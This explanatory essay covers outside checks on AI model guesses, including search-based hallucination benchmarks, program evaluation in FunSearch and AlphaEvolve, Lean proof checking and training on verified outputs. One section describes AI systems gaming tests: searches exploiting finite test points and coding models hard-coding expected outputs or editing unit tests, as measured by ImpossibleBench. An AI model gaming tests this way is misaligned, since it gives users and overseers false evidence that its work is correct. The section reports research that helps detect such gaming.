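An outside test checks a model's guess against evidence that does not come from the model's own weights. The evidence can be a document, the output of a program, or a proof that a computer has checked line by line. For example, someone can check a birthday against a birth certificate even if the date never appeared in any training text. This check doesn't require a stronger model, and it works as well on a very capable model as on a weak one.

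Some of these tests settle more than others. A document found by search can be wrong, and a model can misread it. Running a program reliably shows what it does, but only for the inputs someone tries. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, but the statement it proves may not be the one people intended.

### Looking things up

Search comes close to solving the problem for short factual questions. GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA's questions correctly when Kalai and colleagues tested it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, cite a score of 95.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search. The two set-ups differ in more than search. About 3% of the test's entries are probably faulty, so the higher score leaves little room for improvement.

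Fan and colleagues wanted a harder test that was closer to how people use chatbots. They collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so every conversation had three turns. They prompted the model under test to cite a source for each factual claim.

An automatic checker then tested each claim by searching the web in up to five rounds and opening the full sources, including PDF files. It decided whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed on either point counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists, but it describes a test whose questions must have answers that do not change over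 time.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three domains with citations, and checked up to five claims per answer. The table shows two models' hallucination rates in percent, first without web search, then with it.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
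| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search helped a great deal with research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and Opus did slightly worse at programming with search than without it.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the 30.2% average as incorrect information "in nearly a third of all cases". The average is hard to describe because it mixes two units. The programming column gives the share of answers that contain at least one invented package or function, while the other columns give the share of individual claims that are wrong. If 30% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error.

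The standard is also strict. For legal claims, the checker is instructed to fail any citation with the wrong year and any description that the source only partly supports. The rates therefore include small inaccuracies as well as complete inventions. They are also for models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two types of failure separately. The table again shows percentages of claims, first without search and then with it.

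| Model | Source does not exist as cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 83.9 → 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 51.6 |

The second column includes most of the first, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the claims with a bad citation from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but misreport it. With search, these fell from 45.4% to 22.6% of all claims for Opus, but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. Search gave GPT-5.2 real papers to cite but didn't make it report their contents more accurately.

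A reader who only checks that a source exists would accept about 94% of the claims that GPT-5.2 made with search, and about half of the accepted claims would be wrong.

One explanation, from Fan and colleagues, is that many research papers are mainly available as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read. If so, better tools for opening documents would remove some of these errors without changing the model.

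The checker makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking the more than 120 claims in ten answers about research. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the checker agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. An earlier checker, which read only the snippets on a results page, reached 81.8%. The new checker agreed with the students 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed. A search test is therefore good at catching invented titles, but about one in eight of its verdicts on whether a source supports a claim is open to dispute.

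### Obscure facts and repeated errors

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about obscure real things. One asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another for the identifier of a paper with six citations. Models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers, and guessed more often on the obscure real ones.

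Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure real paper than an invented one, because the real title leaves a faint trace in the training data. This complicates tests such as PHANTOMBENCH, which uses invented names as a stand-in for rare real ones. Such tests may rank models correctly but make all of them look more cautious than they are. The result is encouraging for outside tests, because anyone can look up the record of an obscure paper.

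Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning cited 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them, or 20%, in later ones. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in every domain except programming, and Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. Repeated references seem too rare to explain the whole rise, at least for Opus. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer detail. In programming, the follow-up questions became narrower, such as asking the model to fix one function, and the rate fell.

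Whatever the main cause, it makes sense to test a claim before the conversation continues, because a false reference left in the conversation becomes part of the model's input for every later question.

### Guesses that a computer can run

Fan and colleagues had a model read each answer and look up its packages and functions on the web. Running the code is a more direct test and would expose many of the same errors. Python, for example, stops with an error message if a program imports a package that isn't installed or calls a function that doesn't exist. But anyone can register a package under a name that a model has made up, so a successful installation doesn't show that the package is safe or does what the model claimed.

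If a computer can score guesses without human help, a system can make a huge number of bad ones and still find good ones. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets among the 6,561 points that have eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points in which no three lie on a line, including lines that run off one side and re-enter on the other. Large cap sets are very hard to find but easy to check. Any two points determine the third point that would complete their line, so a program only has to make sure, for each pair in the set, that this third point is not in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs to check.

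The language model in FunSearch wrote a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless it completed a line. The score was the number of points in the finished set. FunSearch discarded functions that crashed or ran for too long, kept high-scoring ones in a database, and put some of these into the next prompt as examples to improve on. It eventually produced a cap set of 512 points. The largest known before had 496.

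The model only had to produce a good function occasionally. It did not have to identify which ones were good, and a wrong guess wasted only computing time.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, works on the same principle but can rewrite entire programs. Its developers say thousands of samples from a language model are enough for AlphaEvolve, while FunSearch used millions. Both systems discard or replace nearly all of their proposals.

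AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. A computer can confirm the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing them, term by term, with the definition of the matrix product. If every term matches, the method works for all such matrices, so there is no need to try examples.

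This check shows whether the method is correct, but not whether it is new. Older methods need even fewer multiplications, but they assume that ab = ba, which isn't true of matrices in general. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, they therefore can't be applied to the blocks of a larger matrix, where most of the savings are. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't require complex numbers.

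Many useful programs can't be checked this exactly. FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into as few boxes as possible, and scored each rule by its results on a sample of problems. A rule that does well on the sample could do worse on other problems, for the same reason that a learner who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 could be wrong.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof covers the cases that no sample can reach. Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that their readers can fill in. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI described its attempts at ten research problems and conceded that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

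Lean is a proof assistant, a program that replaces most of the work of reviewing a proof with a mechanical check. The user writes the theorem in a formal language and then gives instructions for proving it, such as "apply this earlier result" or "split into two cases". Lean turns these instructions into a complete proof in which every inference is explicit. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, compares each inference with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on how plausible the argument looks, so fluent writing doesn't help a false proof pass.

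Lean allows some shortcuts that a reader has to check for. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. A user can also add an assumption as an axiom, and could then prove almost anything from it. Both are easy to find because Lean can list all the axioms behind a theorem.

It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. The statement "a − b is never less than 0" is therefore a theorem about Lean's natural numbers, although it is false for ordinary subtraction. Similarly, a theorem about all objects with certain properties is true but worthless if no object has them. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement, and only someone who knows what the theorem should mean can notice the problem.

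### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave this kind of test a large public trial on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI released Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain issues.

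About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean version, so only people or other models can check their proofs.

The warning proved right within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722 released, but this is not an error rate, because one day is far too short for experts to read them all.

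Lean's kernel would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign, but it would not detect every problem that led to a revision. A missing citation doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, and a proof with a badly chosen hypothesis may be valid but establish a less interesting result than the title suggests.

The ten results that OpenAI released earlier, in August, and announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, show why people need to check formal statements. People and the model first turned the model's arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them, according to OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, a misunderstanding can enter both. People still have to compare the statement with the original problem, but that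 may mean checking a few lines instead of hundreds of pages.

Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. A proof assistant can't settle this disagreement, because a theorem can be true without its proof being original. Search is a better test for originality, although an idea that somebody else expressed in different words is hard to find.

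Willison (2026) also noted in August that OpenAI had reported what its successes cost but not how many problems the model had failed to solve. The October release gave the number of problems, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company published the results it considered significant enough. We can't calculate a success rate by dividing 372 by 4,000, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. Readers don't need the success rate to trust a theorem that has a formal proof, but it matters a lot for a proof in ordinary language because it indicates how many wrong arguments the same process produces.

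The remaining proofs are slow to check. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarizes an article from The Conversation, whose author asked a senior colleague to try to read one of the manuscripts. The colleague found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. The author also gave a prominent result to GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled it a serious hallucination. That label is weak evidence against the result because the model produced it just by reading the text, and the author does not claim that it refutes the proof.

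Formalising a proof can take less time than finding it. OpenAI says that its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs to the October collection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

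### When a test is worth its cost

A formal proof that takes 17 hours is excessive for a question about a restaurant's opening times. Whether to test a guess depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how much time and other resources the test takes.

Suppose a guess has a 70% chance of being right, an error costs 9, and a decisive test costs 1. A decisive test is one that accepts every true guess and no false one. Answering without a test has an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so paying 1 for the test is better. In general, with p for the probability that the guess is right, c for the cost of the test and L for the loss from an error, testing beats answering when

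c < (1 − p)·L

With these costs, a guess is worth testing if it is less than about 89% likely to be right. Above that, an error is so unlikely that testing costs more than it saves on average.

The rule leaves out a third option, which is to abstain. To include it, we need the value V of a right answer. If the system withholds guesses that fail the test, the expected values are:

| Choice | Expected value | With p = 0.7, V = 5, L = 9, c = 1 |
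|---|---|---|
| Answer without a test | pV − (1 − p)L | 0.8 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then answer or abstain | pV − c | 2.5 |

Even a decisive test is better than abstaining only if pV is greater than c. In the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a right answer earns 1 point. At that value, testing has an expected value of −0.3 and answering has one of −2, so the system should abstain.

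With V = 5, the system should abstain if its guess is less than 20% likely to be right, test the guess if the probability is between 20% and 89%, and answer without testing if it is higher. This requires the model to estimate that probability with rough accuracy. An overconfident model will skip tests it should run, which is another reason calibration matters.

A test that makes some errors can be worth more than a decisive one if it uses far fewer resources. GPT-5's two-answer check on SimpleQA passed 86% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. A check with those pass rates has an expected value of about 2.0, after subtracting 0.1 for the resources it uses. The decisive test is worth 2.5 if 1 is subtracted for its resources, but only 1.5 if 2 is subtracted.

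Running a quick test first, and a slower one only on the guesses that pass, makes most sense when nearly all guesses are bad. AlphaEvolve's users can set up its evaluation this way, so that a program runs on hard cases only after it has done well on easy ones. When most guesses are good, the first test mainly adds work and rejects some good guesses.

The lawyers who relied on invented cases had to pay $5,000. If a mistake costs that much and looking up a case takes $5 worth of a lawyer's time, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the case is invented exceeds 0.1%. The error rates for legal claims in HalluHard are hundreds of times higher, though many of those errors are less serious than an invented case.

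### Claims that no available test settles

Some questions have a right answer but no surviving evidence. If nobody kept the minutes of a town meeting and everyone who attended has died, neither a search nor a program can establish who spoke first, and an empty search result means little. HalluHard's checker treats a citation as false if it can't find the source, which is reasonable for court cases and research papers because courts and publishers keep records of them. The same rule would reject most true statements about what ordinary people ate on a given day, because few people record their meals.

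For other questions, such as who will be Russia's president in 2080, the evidence doesn't exist yet. But we can test the forecaster by checking how often it is right across many predictions about nearer events. A good record justifies some trust in its next forecast, though that forecast could still be wrong.

Claims about what would have happened if a war had ended a year earlier are even harder to test, because no later event will reveal the answer. Historians can test parts of such a claim, like how much food a country had left, but not the conclusion. Judgements about which of two novels is better are hard to test for a different reason, which is that people who agree on all the facts may still disagree.

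A system that discarded every guess that did not pass a test could not answer questions on any of these subjects. People often want a well-informed guess about them, so a system is more useful if it gives the guess with its reasons and labels it as a guess.

### Passing a weak test without solving the problem

An incomplete test can do more harm when a system searches for guesses that pass it. A test that wrongly accepts one bad proposal in 10,000 would look nearly perfect in a trial of a few hundred, but it would accept about 100 bad proposals in a search through a million.

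Systems like AlphaEvolve make the problem worse because they build new proposals from the highest scorers. If an early proposal scores higher because of a flaw in the test, later ones will exploit the flaw more effectively. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) encountered this "cheating phenomenon", as they call it, when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. A problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the test evaluates it only at a finite number of points. The search can then find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. Testing more points makes this harder, but only an exact argument about the whole function rules it out.

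Language models that write software can exploit tests more openly. Programmers often describe in words what a program should do and add unit tests, which are short checks that compare its output with the expected result for particular inputs. A model can pass these by storing the expected results and printing them, or by editing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, and a model can pass only by ignoring or getting around them. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 passed more than half of the tasks.

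Hiding the test files from the models brought cheating close to zero, but also made ordinary tasks harder for them to solve. Programmers use failed tests to find errors in a program, and a model that can't see the tests loses that information. Developers can reduce this conflict by letting the model read some tests and judging its work by others it has never seen.

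## Training on guesses that have passed a test

Withholding a false guess protects the reader but does not change the model, which may make the same guess again. Developers can also train the model on the guesses that pass a test. In the strongest form of this proposal, the model works out what its training data imply, tests the results, discards those that fail and learns from the rest. Errors in the test matter more with this approach, because a false guess that passes becomes training data.

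### Deductive Closure Training

A model trained on the sentence "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is, even though the sentence implies the answer. Training raises the probability of statements in the data, but not necessarily of the statements they imply. The complete set of those implied statements is called the deductive closure. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-step method that uses a model to write out part of this closure and then trains the model on it.

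1. Collect seed statements, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to list statements that follow from each seed, and others that contradict it.
3. For every statement, including the seed, read the probability that the model gives to the label "true" rather than "false".
4. Rule out any labelling in which the seed is true but one of its implications is false or one of its contradictions is true.
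5. Multiply the probabilities of the labels together, and choose the remaining labelling with the highest product.
6. Fine-tune the model on the statements that this labelling marks as true.

Suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model gives it a 60% probability of being true. From this the model derives "Australia's capital is on the coast" (30%), and it also writes the contradiction "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (80%). The last statement conflicts with the first, and it conflicts with the second because Canberra is inland. Each statement can be labelled true or false, so there are eight possible labellings.

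| Sydney | On the coast | Canberra | Probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.336 | no |
| false | false | true | 0.224 | yes |
| true | true | true | 0.144 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.096 | yes |
| true | false | false | 0.084 | no |
| false | false | false | 0.056 | yes |
| true | true | false | 0.036 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.024 | yes |

If the model labelled each statement separately, it would mark both the Sydney and Canberra statements as true. Under the rule, they can't both be true, and the most probable remaining labelling marks only the Canberra statement as true. The model therefore trains on the Canberra statement, which is correct, and drops the Sydney statement, a seed it had rated more likely true than false.

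The check is weaker than full consistency because it compares each statement only with the seed. If the seed is false, the other statements can contradict each other. The check therefore allows the fourth row, in which Canberra is the capital and the capital is on the coast.

### What the training improved

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B. One test used CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and other things. The model wrote its own seeds, so it received no new facts from outside.

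| Training data | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| The model's seeds only | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency check | 77.5% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, with the check | 83.5% |

The full method cut wrong judgements from 28.3% to 16.5%. The seeds alone produced more than two thirds of that gain. Adding the derived statements improved the result with the check and worsened it without. We would expect this if the check matters, but the results varied by about three to five percentage points between runs, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain.

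After training, the model's answers also contradicted each other less often. CREAK includes 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. In one pair, for example, the claims are that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The model labeled both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and in 19.2% afterwards.

Another experiment used trusted seeds about celebrities and their parents, with each seed's label fixed as "true". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 2.2% of the reversed questions, such as the one about Karen Lawrence's child. After Deductive Closure Training, it answered 48.3% correctly, though its accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The gain was much smaller when the model had learned descriptions of people, such as that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany. Its accuracy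 at naming the person from the description rose from 3.7% to 10.7%.

The training data imply the answers to the reversed questions, so those questions are not gaps. But the statements a model derives as implications also include guesses. MQUAKE, a test of how well models absorb new information, supplied the false statement that Chauncey Billups, an American basketball player, is associated with the sport of pesäpallo. The model had already learned that pesäpallo is popular in Finland, and it inferred that Billups was born there. The inference that Raul speaks French was of the same kind. Akyürek and colleagues read a sample of the statements derived from MQUAKE and found that only about a third followed strictly from the information supplied.

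In an optional double-check, the model judges whether each derived statement really follows from the seed or contradicts it. In a sample of 100 statements from the CREAK experiment, 74 were valid. The double-check kept 33, of which 27 were valid, so it discarded 47 valid statements to remove 20 invalid ones. This loss may be acceptable when the model can easily write more statements.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that this kind of training helps if two conditions hold. At least a share p* of the model's seed answers must be right, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the model's chance of answering a new question correctly by at least 1/p*, on average. For example, if 80% of the seed answers are right, a correct related answer would have to raise a 40% chance to at least 50%. The proof leaves out the consistency check, so it shows how related answers can help but not how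 much the check adds.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence across a whole collection of claims. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the true-or-false labels that give the highest value of

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label after reading the other claims with their labels. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labeled "true". α, which Wen and colleagues initially set to 50, controls how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

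For example, the claims to be labelled might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Only one claim in each pair can be true. If the claim for honesty is labelled true, a model can easily predict that the claim for correct code is too, so this labelling scores well. Labelling the two reversed claims true would also form a pattern, but a less likely one given what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

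The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if U goes up. Early on, it sometimes keeps a result that lowers U, which helps it escape a bad start. The developers then fine-tune the model on the labels the search found.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on three kinds of labels.

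| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and false answers | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K, right and wrong solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca, the better of two replies | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

For Alpaca, each reference label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. Without training, the models scored about 60%, 48% and 50%.

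The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to false guesses, because the benchmark's questions invite common misconceptions. Labels that marked popular errors as true could also have been fairly coherent, but the search found labels almost as useful as the correct ones. The answers might have been in Llama 3's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues could not inspect that data, but they argue that the model's low scores before training make this less of a concern.

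Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that rule. The search also failed on Alpaca when they removed the contradiction count. It almost always gave every claim the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

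For a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one guided by labels from this method and the other by human labels. Another model scored them about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better.

Better labels don't necessarily mean fewer invented facts. This method and the CREAK test both measure how well a model judges claims someone else wrote. Davidson and colleagues found that a model can recognise facts it cannot produce, so getting better at judging claims may not make a model more accurate when it writes a biography itself.

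### What happens without a test

Training on a model's output without testing it first can make later models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that if each model learns from the previous one's output, rare content disappears first. Later models may produce text that bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers call this model collapse.

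*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls it ten times, gets no 2, and makes a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die made the same way from its rolls. The chance that a particular number is missing from ten rolls is (5/6)¹⁰, about 16%, and the chance that at least one number is missing is about 73%.

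Facts can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model memorises N training sentences perfectly, then prints N sentences picked from them at random, with replacement. The chance that a singleton is missing from the new text is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% for any large N. A model trained only on the new text would lack those missing facts.

Real models also make errors that more samples would not remove. A network may be too simple to represent the data, or training may not find the best weights. Either problem can lead the model to assign probability to things that never occur in the original data, and the next model then learns them as if they were real.

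Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement data set of the same size, and trained the next model on that. Later models wrote more of the text to which the original model assigned the highest probability. They also wrote some text that the original model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval English churches, a model one generation after the original wrote about "St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires".

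When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance got only slightly worse.

### The dispute over model collapse

How worrying this is depends partly on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. A group led by Gerstgrasser saw the same graph as evidence that the model had avoided collapse, because the error did not keep rising.

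Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly that many of the alarming experiments delete all the old data after every round. In reality, the web still contains what people wrote before, and developers have kept copies. They cite experiments and proofs showing that the average error grows without limit if generated data replace the old data, but stays within a limit if they are added to it, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Dohmatob and others argue that training on mixed data still harms performance unless the generated share becomes negligible. The two positions are partly compatible, since an error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would be with real data alone.

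*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) also describes keeping some human-written data as a simple remedy. But a low average error can hide the loss of rare facts, because they contribute little to the average. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to be lost even under realistic conditions, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. The loss of rare facts is the more relevant risk for hallucination, because models already guess most about rarely mentioned people and works.

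### How good the verifier has to be

Testing the generated data is another way to prevent collapse, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that the test need not be perfect. They analyse a learner that sorts examples into two classes using labels from an existing model. Let p be the share of these labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. With unlimited data, training succeeds if

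p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that more right labels than wrong ones pass the test. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1, so the condition holds only if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones raises that limit to about 82%.

In the theorem, accuracy is 100% below the limit and 0% above it. The learner fits one rule to all the examples, so it can average out the wrong labels as long as they are in the minority. This works for a pattern such as the boundary between two classes, but not for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because a wrong birthday can't be corrected using other people's birthdays.

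Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. They found that the model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it. Its usual answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%.

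New models trained on these answers untested did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the original had. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. A verifier that kept every good answer and roughly half of the bad ones was about the weakest that still gave an improvement. The theorem suggests that a model that is wrong 80% of the time would need a stricter verifier, but it covers two classes, and eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways.

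A model that performs a task better is not always better at verifying the results. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write summaries of news articles, then trained it on a selection of them. Llama-2 improved when it selected the summaries using its own probabilities. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but using it to select them was about as useful as choosing at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. The summaries also covered more articles than Llama-2's original training did, so part of the improvement may come from the new articles.

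### Repeating the cycle

The theorem covers one round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model generates, filters and retrains many times. In the paper's linear model, the result moves towards the values that the verifier treats as correct, even if those values are wrong.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's tests centre on 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and 11. A model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and ends up close to 11, so its error falls from 4 to about 1. A model that starts at 9.5 moves to 10.25, then 10.63, and continues towards 11, so its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then rises towards 1. A stricter verifier with the same bias would bring both models close to 11 faster.

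Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its pictures that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off earlier or got worse, and without a verifier it got much worse. The generator thus gained information about real digits it had never seen, which came from the verifier's training data.

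Yi and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its best news summaries, and it also improved for several rounds before levelling off. They chose the best summaries using a score based on the words each shared with summaries written by people. This score is a weak test of factual accuracy, since a summary that gets one name wrong may lose only one matching word.

### Coherence and truth

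The main objection to learning from coherent guesses is that false statements can be consistent with each other. Suppose the model in the Australian example had given a probability of 90% to Sydney being the capital, 80% to the capital being on the coast and 30% to Canberra being the capital. The best allowed labelling would then make Sydney the capital, so the model would train on two false statements and discard the true one.

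The MQUAKE experiment shows that training can produce this kind of coherence. Its new "facts" were deliberately false, and a model scored points for answering follow-up questions as if they were true. With 1,000 such statements, the model gave the expected answer 4.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.4% after Deductive Closure Training. The method is useful for updating a model when the world changes, but it works just as well on false information. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that people could use it to make misinformation more consistent, and that it might preserve hallucinations in areas their tests did not cover.

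Wen and colleagues cite a related objection by Farquhar and others to an earlier method, which looked for truth inside a model using only logical consistency. Many features other than truth are also logically consistent, so the method may find one of those instead. Wen and colleagues reply that their method also requires the labels to predict one another. This made a large difference on TruthfulQA, where the earlier method reached 63.0% and theirs 90.9%. But it does not fully answer the objection, because the labels could still follow some other idea that is natural to the model, as they did with the poems.

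Coherence can favour the truth when a statement has many connections to what the model has already learned. If Sydney were Australia's capital, much of what people have written about Canberra would be wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more formal version of this idea, in which the pretrained model serves as a prior, a starting estimate of which answers are likely. It describes the whole process as semi-supervised, even though the last stage uses no labels. Human writing therefore anchors the result, but it also contains misconceptions and covers some subjects very thinly.

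A stranger's birthday has few such connections. If the model guesses 15 June, it can deduce the person's star sign and, if it also guesses the year, their age on any date. These statements agree with one another, but so would statements deduced from any of the other 364 dates, so checking for consistency can't identify the true date.

Trusted seeds can help only with statements they are connected to. If a reliable source gives a person's birthday, the model can safely deduce their star sign, but a source that gives only their address doesn't help it work out the birthday. A false seed that developers have fixed as true does more damage than an ordinary error, because the method rejects whatever contradicts the seed and trains the model on what follows from it.

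Outside checks are a stronger test because they can reject a statement that fits everything else. For example, the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from mathematicians' grades before it graded new proofs automatically. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* warns that without outside checks, flawed reflection can reinforce a model's incorrect beliefs.

Training on a false guess can also make it harder to detect. When a model's guesses about a person's birthday vary, agreement tests can flag them. But if a wrong date passes a weak test and the developers train on it, the model may give that date every time, and agreement tests would no longer catch the error.
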